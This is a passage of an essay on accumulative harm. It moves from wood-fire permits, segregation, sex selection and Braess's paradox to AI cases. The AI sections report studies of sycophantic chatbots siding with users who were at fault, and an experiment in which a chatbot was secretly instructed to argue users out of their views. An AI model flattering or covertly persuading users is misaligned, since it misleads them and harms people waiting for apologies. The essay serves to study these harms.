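Replacing private restraint with public limits can be unfair to people who behaved well. Suppose 40 residents chose not to light fires last winter for their neighbours' sake, while 60 lit them. If the planner gives this winter's permits to those 60, she rewards the residents who ignored their duty.

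### Who should pay once the harm is done

If the smoke comes down anyway, somebody has to pay the doctors. The people who lit the fires seem the natural ones to pay, but with 100 fires each of them can say that hers made no difference. Barry and Øverland consider a similar excuse in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into a lake until the rising water drowns Robinson on his island, though 50 of them, or fewer, would have been enough. Tom, one of the 51, knows this, so he might argue that he had no reason to hold back. But suppose someone could still save Robinson by imposing a large burden on each of the 51. Barry and Øverland find it plausible that this would be permissible, and that it would be wrong to impose as much on a bystander. Anyone who thinks Tom did nothing wrong has to explain why it is permissible to impose more on him than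 on a bystander.

Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts that contributing to a harm is enough to make someone liable. His example is a neighbourhood where a new supermarket opens and people gradually stop using the small shops. The shopkeepers lose their livelihoods, and every customer who switched contributed to that. Yet the customers don't seem to owe the shopkeepers anything special. Society as a whole should provide and pay for a safety net.

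Jubb explains this by how much control people have over what they become liable for. To avoid harming the shopkeepers, customers would have to track the combined effects of everybody's shopping, which is far too much to ask when a safety net costs each person so little. A factory that pours waste into a river, by contrast, can treat the waste or change its methods at a reasonable cost, and it can probably afford to pay for the damage. If the public paid instead, the factory would have little reason to stop. Jubb would therefore hold contributors liable only if they could have avoided contributing without much difficulty or expense, if paying would not ruin them, and if the threat of liability would not deter people from valuable activities.

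When those conditions hold, Jubb thinks contributors should pay in proportion to what they contributed. A factory that released 20 percent of the waste should pay 20 percent of the cost, even if the river received four times as much waste as it took to kill the fish. Its share depends on what it chose to release, not on whether that waste made a difference. The residents' excuse therefore fails. If the smoke has done 1,000 units of harm and all 100 residents could easily have gone without a fire, each should pay for 10 units. Parfit and Kagan rejected equal shares as a measure of what difference an act makes, but Jubb uses shares only to divide the cost.

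Jubb's rule conflicts with Cooter and Porat's. For the five factories that together exceeded their target by 100 units, Jubb's principle suggests charging the two larger ones 25 units each and the three smaller ones about 17 each. Under Cooter and Porat's rule, every factory owes 100. Proportional shares are easier to defend to those who pay, but the agency has to measure each factory to calculate them, and they give the factories too little reason to cut back.

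Jubb doubts that his conditions cover all of people's greenhouse gas emissions, because some are so burdensome to avoid. Some fires could be too. A resident with no other heating may have lit a fire every night last winter and added more smoke than anyone. If the planner now puts the heaviest contributors at the back of the queue for permits, that resident will be among the first to go without heating.

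## What cases from human society show about predicting accumulative harm

Every method of sharing out the fires requires the planner to know that the town's air can take 60 of them. She can at least measure the smoke leaving the chimneys. Other accumulative harms depend on how people respond to one another, and a list of everybody's preferences may not help her predict what will happen.

Social scientists have studied three cases closely, and the harm builds up differently in each. When households choose where to live, their choices can push other households past the threshold at which they decide to move. Parents' wish for a son skewed the sex ratio only in combination with other changes. Drivers who pick the fastest route each delay others slightly, and the delays add up.

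### Households that would accept a mixed street

The economist Thomas Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how much separation can come from individual choices alone. He took a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, placed 138 counters of two colours on it at random, and left the other squares empty. Each counter stands for a household, and the rules are simple enough to play out with coins:

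- A household's neighbours are those on the eight squares around it.
- A household is content if at least half of its neighbours share its colour.
- Discontented households take turns to move to the nearest empty square where they would be content.
- The game ends when nobody wants to move.

At the start of one of Schelling's runs, 43 households were discontented, and about half of the average household's neighbours shared its colour. By the end, that share was about 80 percent, and the number of households with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the households in a different order from the same starting position, the share reached about 90 percent. Yet a chessboard pattern of alternating colours would have satisfied every household.

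The separation grows because one move can cause others. Suppose a household has six neighbours, three of its own colour and three of the other, which is just enough to keep it content. If one of its own colour leaves, only two of the remaining five share its colour, so the household leaves too. Its move may upset households it leaves behind and households of the other colour where it arrives.

Schelling also tried milder demands.

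| What each household wants | Neighbours of its own colour at the end |
|---|---|
| About a third alike, with equal numbers of each colour | Under 60% |
| About a third alike, with one colour outnumbered two to one | About 67% for the minority, 80% for the majority |
| Three like neighbours on the eight squares, whoever is on the rest | Just over 75% |
| At least half alike, with equal numbers | About 80% to 90% |

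The households in the third row would be content as a local minority, with five of their eight neighbours being the other colour. They still end up almost as separated as households that insist on half their neighbours being their own colour.

The difference between the first and last rows is worrying for a planner. Schelling found that separation rises rapidly as the demand goes from about 35 percent to 50 percent, so if her survey was off by ten points, she could expect a mixed town and get a divided one. According to American Scientist (2013), it was mathematically unclear for years how the degree of separation depends on individual intolerance. The practical way to find out was to run the model.

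Everybody on the finished board is content, so nobody in the model is harmed. Separation does harm when it damages something people have a stake in, for example if schools on one side of town get less money. It also leaves little choice for people who would like to live in a mixed area. Schelling observed that in American cities it was hard to find a neighbourhood where neither white nor nonwhite residents made up more than about three-quarters, and nearly impossible to find one that would stay that way long enough for someone to pay off a house.

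It is less clear how much of this came from mild preferences. Schelling left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, and said his own subject might deserve only third place behind them. In his notes *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the way racial segregation arose in America. A landlord who turns away black tenants harms them directly, and a test of his preference alone would detect that harm.

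In Schelling's related account of "tipping", white residents start to leave a neighbourhood once its minority share passes some level, and each departure encourages more. Economists have looked for this effect in American census data from 1970 to 2000. David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein found behaviour like this in most cities, with tipping points at minority shares from 5 to 20 percent. William Easterly used data from the same decades and found that the tipping model mostly failed. White residents had left almost all-white neighbourhoods faster than mixed ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

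Even the favourable result is of limited use to a planner, because a tipping point measured in one city could be wrong by a factor of four in another. If white families start to leave when the minority share is 5 percent, at least some of them are much less tolerant than Schelling's households, although their leaving may cause more tolerant neighbours to follow.

### Parents who would like a son

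When parents don't select for sex, women give birth to about 104 to 107 boys for every 100 girls. From the 1980s, the ratio rose well above this range in several Asian countries.

| Country | Boys per 100 girls at the official peak | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 116.5 (1990) | 105 (2020) |
| China | about 121 (2004) | about 111 (2020) |
| India | about 114 (2003–05) | about 110 (2018–20) |

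The preference for sons is much older than these figures. In *The Estimation of the Number of Aborted Girls in South Korea*, the economist Hyunkuk Cho (2025) traces it to the Choson dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910. Under its family system, the eldest son became head of the family and property passed down the male line. But parents who wanted a son then could only keep having children until they got one, which does not change the ratio of boys to girls.

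To see why, suppose that 1,000 couples want a son, that boys and girls are equally likely, and that each couple stops after its first son or its second child. Five hundred couples have a boy and stop. The other 500 have a girl and try again, which produces another 250 boys and 250 girls. The total is 750 boys and 750 girls.

Now suppose that one in seven of the couples with a daughter uses a prenatal test and abortion to make sure the second child is a boy. There are then about 786 boys and 714 girls, or 110 boys for every 100 girls. That ratio is 10 percent above the starting ratio, about as far above normal as South Korea's was in 1990, even though only 7 percent of all the couples have selected a son.

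Sungho Cho (2024), in *Sex-Ratio-at-Birth Imbalances and the Sex Ratio at Marriage in Korea*, says that a skewed sex ratio at birth required a preference for sons, smaller families and technology that reveals the sex of a fetus. South Korean birth records fit this account. The ratio for first children mostly stayed normal, but in 1990 there were 193.7 boys for every 100 girls among third and later children, when parents were running out of chances to have a son. In China, according to *Sex selection and non‐invasive prenatal testing*, access to ultrasound explains about 40 to 50 percent of the rise in the ratio of boys to girls at birth since the 1980s.

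Kashyap and Villavicencio (2016), in *The Dynamics of Son Preference, Technology Diffusion, and Fertility Decline*, simulated how the three conditions in the title together affect the ratio of boys to girls at birth. They found that South Korea's ratio rose while the preference for sons was already weakening, because prenatal testing was spreading quickly. A planner who had surveyed only parents' wishes might have predicted that the ratio would fall. In the model, the ratio can become skewed even if only 20 to 30 percent of people want a son.

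Some of the harm from preferring sons is not accumulative and can be detected by looking at one family. *Old Habits Die Hard*, for example, describes parents who give daughters less food, health care or schooling. The shortage of women is accumulative because it results from many families' choices together. Hyunkuk Cho estimates that South Korean parents aborted about 340,000 girls between 1981 and 2010, with a range of about 250,000 to 430,000 depending on which sex ratio he treats as normal.

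By 2021, according to Sungho Cho's figures, South Korea had 19.6 percent more unmarried men than unmarried women. The excess was over 30 percent in the two south-eastern provinces where births had been most skewed toward boys, while Seoul had nearly equal numbers. Skewed births have also had consequences across borders. In 2019 Human Rights Watch documented traffickers who sold women from northern Myanmar to Chinese families as brides.

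Sex selection explains only part of the shortage of wives in South Korea, because births were also falling and men there tend to marry women about three years younger. Boys born in 1981 outnumbered girls born in 1984 by about 125,000, and Hyunkuk Cho estimates that selective abortion accounts for only about 7,000 of that gap. Boys born in 1990 outnumbered girls born in 1993 by about 17,000, but without selection there would have been about 12,000 more girls than boys. Young people's migration towards the capital also contributes to the shortage in the provinces.

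South Korea's ratio fell from about 115 in 1994 to 108 in 1997 and was back within the natural range by 2007. In 1994 the government had increased the penalties for doctors who told parents the sex of a fetus. The speed of the first fall suggests that this helped, since attitudes rarely change so much in three years. (Abortion had been illegal all along, but the authorities tolerated it.)

Attitudes changed too. The share of married women who said they wanted a son fell from 18 percent in 2000 to 5.7 percent in 2015. Among people with one child, slightly more preferred a son than a daughter in 2004, but by 2015, 43 percent preferred a daughter and 36 percent a son. Still, *Old Habits Die Hard* describes a preference for sons that lingered while the ratio was returning to normal, which supports the view that a planner can limit an outcome without removing the preferences behind it.

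### Drivers who take the fastest road

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can slow everyone down. Easley and Kleinberg (2012), in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*, explain the paradox with 4,000 drivers who all travel from the same start to the same destination, through either A or B. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

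The drivers split evenly, because if one route were slower, some would switch. Each route then takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the council opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. Drivers can use it to take both narrow roads and no wide ones. The first driver to try this arrives in 40.01 minutes, and others follow. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, which is still less than the 45 minutes on a wide road, so everyone ends up using the link. The journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, but going back to an old route would take 85.

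The table shows what happens along the way, if the drivers who stay off the shortcut divide equally between the old routes.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Their journey (minutes) | Journey on the old routes (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

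The shortcut is faster than the old routes in every row, so drivers always have a reason to switch to it. A small trial would also mislead the council, because the average journey time is slightly lower than before with 500 drivers on the shortcut, and still no higher than before with 1,000.

Each driver on a narrow road adds 0.01 minutes, or 0.6 seconds, to the journey of every other driver on it. When all 4,000 drivers take the second narrow road instead of the wide one, each saves 5 minutes by doing so but adds about 40 minutes (3,999 × 0.01) to the others' combined travel time. No other driver would notice 0.6 seconds, but together the drivers lose 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, each time they all make the journey.

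If the council could choose everyone's route, it would keep the link open. HEGL, a mathematics lab at Heidelberg University, notes in *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem* that the best possible average is below 65 minutes. The second row shows this average, 64.7 minutes, with 500 drivers taking the shortcut and 3,500 having slower journeys than before. The council would have to decide who gets the shortcut, much as the planner has to decide who gets the 60 fires. Closing the link makes the average journey only about 19 seconds longer than the best possible and treats everyone alike.

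Traffic engineers can sometimes work out the most harm a new road could do without predicting every journey. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if delays on each road rise in a straight line with traffic, a new road cannot increase total travel time by more than a third once drivers have settled on their routes. To rely on this limit, engineers need to know that delays do rise that way.

Evidence from real roads suggests that closing a road can speed up traffic. Traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and congestion in Manhattan eased when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. However, closing a road can also lead people not to drive. After a fire closed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges carried more cars, but fewer cars crossed the river in total. Traffic may therefore speed up after a closure partly because people make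 fewer journeys, rather than because drivers choose better routes as in Braess's example.

### A railway that people wanted to keep

The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described a more general version of the problem in a 1966 essay, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It was the only reliable way to get there in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. They were dismayed when the railway closed the line in May 1959, but they had mostly stopped using it, and it earned too little to stay open.

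Each traveller had decided only how to make one journey, but the railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. Alfred Kahn argued that if 100 consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large change X, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for X. They can therefore suffer from "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

He suggested asking each person how much she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the line open. If that is more than she spent, the market did not reflect the railway's full value to her. Suppose the line costs $50,000 a year to run, and 1,000 residents each spend $40 a year on tickets but would pay $60 to be sure of a train when it snows. The railway earns $40,000 and closes, although the residents would have paid $60,000 to keep it open.

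This is the same failure as a separate vote on each fire, except that nobody holds a vote. Even a complete record of people's choices can therefore leave out something they care about. The Ithaca travellers bought few tickets, so an aggregator that learned only from ticket sales would rate their desire for a railway as low.

### What each test would have caught

A joint test would have caught all of these harms if the person applying it had known enough. The other tests would have caught only some of them.

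| Harm | Isolated test | Marginal test | What the joint test needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated neighbourhoods | Misses it | Usually misses it | How many like neighbours households want, and how they respond to one another's moves |
| Shortage of women | Misses it before prenatal testing, can detect it afterwards | Misses it before prenatal testing, can detect it afterwards | Family size, access to testing, and who will look for a partner a generation later |
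| Slower journeys | Detects it if fractions of a second count | Detects it if fractions of a second count | How delays rise with traffic, and which routes drivers will switch to |

In Schelling's model, one household that moves while all the others stay put hardly changes the mix. When neighbourhoods separate, they would usually have ended up about as separated if any one household had stayed, though occasionally its move may have set off a chain of others.

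The harm from sex selection is easier to detect one case at a time. In a population that already has more men than women, a couple that has a son instead of a daughter adds one man and removes one woman, so on average another man goes without a wife. Either single-preference test can detect this harm, but only if it includes effects decades ahead and does not round the effect on each of several hundred thousand men down to zero. In 1960, before ultrasound, the same couple's preference would have correctly passed. An aggregator that tests a preference only once will miss harms that begin when the technology changes.

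The drivers fail both single-preference tests as long as the tests count an effect as small as 0.6 seconds. The Ithaca travellers pass both, because making one journey by car doesn't close a railway, and forgoing it doesn't save one whose income is already far below its costs. To detect that harm, a joint test would need to take into account the railway's costs and how much the trains were worth to people who rarely took them.

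Most of this knowledge is about how people will act once others have acted, or what a new technology will let them do. Almost none of it is about what individuals want. Nobody planning for South Korea in 1960 could reasonably have foreseen the sex ratio at birth in 1990. But the harm was visible in birth records some 20 years before the children reached the usual age for marriage, especially to anyone who looked beyond the national average. Meh, Jha and Franco (2022), in *Trends in female-selective abortion among Asian diasporas in the United States*, used 18.4 million birth records to compare the sex ratio of children born after daughters with that of children born after sons. This kind of comparison can reveal sex selection while the overall ratio still looks nearly normal.

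A planner who cannot predict a harm may be able to watch for it instead, if she can still act when it appears. A council can close a link road the day after traffic slows, but separated neighbourhoods are much harder to mix again. Schelling pointed out that complete separation is stable if nobody is willing to be in a very small minority, because nobody will move first. By the time young men in Korea's south-eastern provinces were looking for wives, no policy could change how many girls had been born 30 years earlier.

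## What AI systems show about harmless requests at scale

A company that runs a chatbot could watch for accumulative harm more easily than most planners can, because every request passes through its computers. The chatbot itself usually answers each user without access to other users' requests, so it has no record of how many similar requests it has already granted.

### Advice that people like to hear

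Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI system for advice about a relationship. After a quarrel, many people want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and that wish seems harmless. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this was in 11 language models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The members had blamed the author of every one of these posts, but the models took the author's side in 51 percent of cases on average. Across a wider range of requests for advice, the models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. (GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family were among the models, so the rates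 may be different for current ones.)

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either agreeable or critical. The table compares participants who got agreeable replies with those who got critical ones.

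| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after an agreeable one. Yet people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent better and were more willing to go back for more.

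These experiments measured what people intended to do after one exchange and did not track whether they later made up. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism that made people humbler than they would have been with no advice.

If the results hold outside the laboratory, a single agreeable reply is not harmless. One person in four who would have apologised or admitted fault after criticism is a large effect, and the harm falls on whoever was waiting for the apology. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, point out that this person may never have used the system. A test of a single reply could detect the harm if it counted people outside the conversation. A developer who asks only whether the user liked the reply will miss it, however many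 conversations there are.

Many small preferences may combine during training. One user's approval hardly changes a model, but developers train models on many users' pooled ratings. If most users rate agreeable replies a little higher, the next model may flatter everybody, including people who would rather hear the truth. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, though their experiments did not test it. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give the example of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. They add that the incentives behind that agreeableness remain.

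### When everyone gets the same suggestion

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who used ideas from a language model wrote better stories, but that their stories were more alike. This loss of variety only shows up when stories are compared, so evaluating each story on its own cannot detect it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite findings that language models can imitate many styles but still produce a narrower range of ideas than people do. They also report that a newer training method, which rewards models for reaching answers that a computer can check, makes the models' reasoning more consistent but less varied. These findings about what models write don't show that anyone is worse off, because on Feinberg's account sameness harms people only if they have a stake in variety.

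People who make decisions as a group may have such a stake. Suppose 25 people vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority is then right about 85 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose a chatbot gives them all the same answer, which has a 75 percent chance of being right, and they all adopt it. Each voter is more reliable than before, but the majority is right only 75 percent of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the chatbot is.

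The first voter to adopt the chatbot's answer makes the majority slightly more reliable. Once 13 have adopted it, the other 12 cannot change the result. Each voter's wish for a better answer therefore passes both the isolated test and the marginal test, just as every fire did when 100 were burning. Only comparing the group with and without the chatbot reveals the loss.

The example exaggerates, because real voters would not all give up their own judgement. But there is some evidence that people give up part of it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who wrote with help from an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards the model's.

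They worry more that people will describe problems in fewer ways in public debate, and will agree because they consulted similar models rather than because they saw the same evidence. This is an argument, and nobody has measured the effect across a whole society. They accept that developers have a commercial reason to make models more varied for scientific research, where a model that keeps proposing the same idea is of little use. But they expect the problem to last in government offices, law and finance, where people often prefer safe and familiar wording.

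### More letters than an office can read

Public offices have long relied on the effort of writing to them to keep letters, appeals and requests within what their staff can read. Opponents can exploit that limit without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent Maricopa County in Arizona so many requests for public records that it had to move staff from running elections to searching for documents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that language models now make it possible to overwhelm an office this way without a campaign, even if every letter is honest, polite and within the rules.

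In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for real cases in 12 countries where AI appeared to have increased demand for government services. They started with 2,288 services and kept only those with evidence of rising demand, a plausible way for AI to have caused it, and an official or reputable source that blamed AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries. In 87 percent of them, people used a language model to write the text and did the rest by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55 percent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI. Some of the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

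The dataset is good evidence that officials in many places believe this is happening, but it doesn't show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues say so, and note that some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. They describe the damage so far as moderate.

A queue shows how the harm could build up. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 appeals a month. If 900 arrive, one more causes hardly any delay. If 1,100 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 every month, and an extra appeal in early January delays every later one by a thousandth of a month, or about 44 minutes. About 13,200 more appeals will arrive during the year, so the extra one adds roughly 13 months of waiting in total. It passes the isolated test, but it fails the marginal test if that test counts delays as short as 44 minutes. Unlike the town with 100 fires, the office gains a little from each appeal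 it avoids, and it can increase its capacity by hiring more staff.

Refusing the extra appeals could do harm too. Some will come from people who always had a good case but could not manage the paperwork, though others will have little chance. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in American federal courts, reports that courts more often dismiss complaints that show signs of AI writing, and that those cases end earlier. But staff still have to read each complaint before anyone can dismiss it, and courts may adopt AI more slowly than the people who write to them.

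An office can also judge from letters how much people care, since few would spend an evening writing about something that hardly matters to them. In the earlier example, 50 keen residents value a fire at 8 units and 50 others value one at 2. If the planner requires a written application that takes 3 units of effort, only the keen residents apply, and each ends up with 8 − 3 = 5 units, for a total of 250. If a chatbot then makes applications effortless, all 100 residents apply, and the planner has to draw lots for 60 fires because she can no longer tell who is keen.

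The keen residents now average 4.8 units each, slightly less than before. But the others average 1.2 units instead of nothing, and the total rises to 300. The planner has lost useful information, yet the town is better off because nobody wastes an evening on a form. On these figures, easier applications are harmful only if the planner needed the effort of applying to keep the number of fires down, and an office that can set its own limit may not need it.

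Governments may find it quicker to restore the effort that a request used to take. They had done so in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered charging again for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some contributions to a public consultation by internet address. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, but they warn that fees and compulsory appointments deter poorer people and people who are less confident online. Someone who has never used a chatbot could lose access because other people have used one. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that governments prepare identity checks, which would let an office set the same limit on requests for each person, like an equal ration of fires, without charging anyone.

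### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If small effects on each user add up, a chatbot that people consult every day might gradually change what a whole country thinks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with it about whatever they liked.

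The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

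| Shift in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect on support runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the effect may have been zero. A one-point shift among 100 million voters would be a million people, but the experiment is too small to show that an effect that small exists.

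The effect seems to have been small mainly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had discussed basic income with the covert chatbot. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the subject. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

This is a serious problem for any estimate that multiplies the result of one laboratory conversation by the number of AI users. It also applies to the experiments on agreeable advice, since researchers chose the subject there too. But people bring their quarrels to chatbots unprompted, so occasions for agreeable advice arise outside the laboratory as well. The covert chatbot was also arguing against people's opinions, which may be harder than confirming them.

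Another part of the experiment suggests that conversations can have lasting effects. Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of that effect remained three weeks later. A field experiment comparing agreeable with critical advice over several months would be a much better guide than either kind of study alone.

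### Safe answers and harmful totals

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) think researchers neglect such long studies because a slow change in someone's outlook is harder to copy and inspect than a dangerous answer. They call this "trajectory neglect". Their example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, but the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts, and over many sessions the person finds it harder to consider others.

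Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, and most of their evidence comes from social media. For example, people who got approval for expressing moral outrage online went on to express more of it. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a chatbot could create a tighter feedback loop because it can rewrite its answer for one person and may remember earlier conversations. They also note that people who use AI companions report feeling less lonely for a while, so repeated use can do good.

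The harm they describe builds up within one person's conversations, whereas smoke builds up from many people's fires. A developer who counts requests across all users would therefore not detect it. The developer would need to follow individual users over time, which raises privacy problems that the planner's count of chimneys does not.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, prefer fixing a model's answers to tracking its users. They propose training models to be as competent as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, rather than to satisfy pooled preferences. People's preferences would still decide matters such as tone, language and disputed trade-offs within those limits. For instance, a model could write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a satisfied customer. It also could not exaggerate how well a treatment works to keep a patient taking it.

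Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate and honest answers but rate flattering ones higher. The experiments on agreeable advice support at least the claim about ratings. Kazeev and Phan also claim that ordinary preferences can ruin a society, citing history and social science rather than experiments with AI. Where officials expect bribes, paying one may seem a normal way to get a permit. A model trained on local approval would help people pay, and together those payments would keep the corrupt system going.

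These limits restrict what each answer may contain, whereas the harm floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed limit what any person may lose in total. The limits on content would rule out the bribe and the false reassurance. But they would allow an honest and lawful appeal no matter how many other people are appealing, and they would allow the chatbot's answer in the example with 25 voters. Accuracy may even make answers more alike, since there are fewer ways to be right about a fact than to be wrong.

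In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems which each behave as intended can still produce bad results together. One study he cites compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents. The underlying models had been trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but scored worse on ethical criteria. In another study, agents that tended to conform to one another could, as a group, reach the opposite position from the one each would have taken alone.

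Großmann concedes that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies show that groups can do worse than their members, which is a weaker claim than his. The wood fires are a clearer example, because it is certain that one fire does no harm and that 100 do.

But good behaviour by each part may be enough to prevent the harm when the parts have access to the total and a rule for responding to it, like the planner who counts the fires she approves. Models from competing developers mostly act separately, and then good behaviour by each one is not enough.

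### One reply for everyone who sends the same message

In its constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to treat a reply as a policy. Claude usually can't tell who is writing, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them.

Suppose 10,000 people ask an AI model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The answer is worth 1 unit to each of the 9,999 who want to avoid an accident, and the other person uses it to do 500 units of harm. Answering everyone yields a net benefit of 9,999 − 500 = 9,499 units, so the model should answer, even though one reply leads to harm. It should refuse if that one person could do more than 9,999 units of harm.

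Like a joint test, this evaluates many replies at once, but it only adds up what each reply does by itself. It is meant to handle uncertainty about who is asking, and the harm comes from a few people with bad intentions. A joint test over different people's preferences evaluates what happens when the replies take effect together, and it can detect harm even when everyone means well.

A developer could extend the policy question to cover some accumulative harm. If 100 residents each asked a chatbot to help them light a fire, it could consider the smoke that would result from helping them all. But it would need information about how many people would ask and how many fires would make the smoke harmful. And if it gave identical replies to identical messages, it could only help all 100 residents or none. It might do better by helping some people at random, or by keeping a shared record of the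 requests it had granted.

Harm is even harder to prevent when it comes from a combination of different messages. Answering everyone who asks how to use bleach on a drain is a good policy, and so is answering everyone who asks about acid descaler, but neither policy stops two tenants from each using one of them on the same drain. A warning in each reply would help in this case because chemists know the combination is dangerous, but there is no list of known dangers for most combinations of requests.

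The policy also covers only the people who use one company's model. If Claude declined to help with tax appeals because the tax office was overwhelmed, people could use another chatbot or pay a lawyer, and those who did neither would lose their chance to appeal. The tax office can set a limit that applies to everybody. A developer can warn the office early, since it may see thousands of similar appeals in its records before they reach the office. Großmann suggests that developers and institutions work together directly when AI begins to overwhelm a public service.
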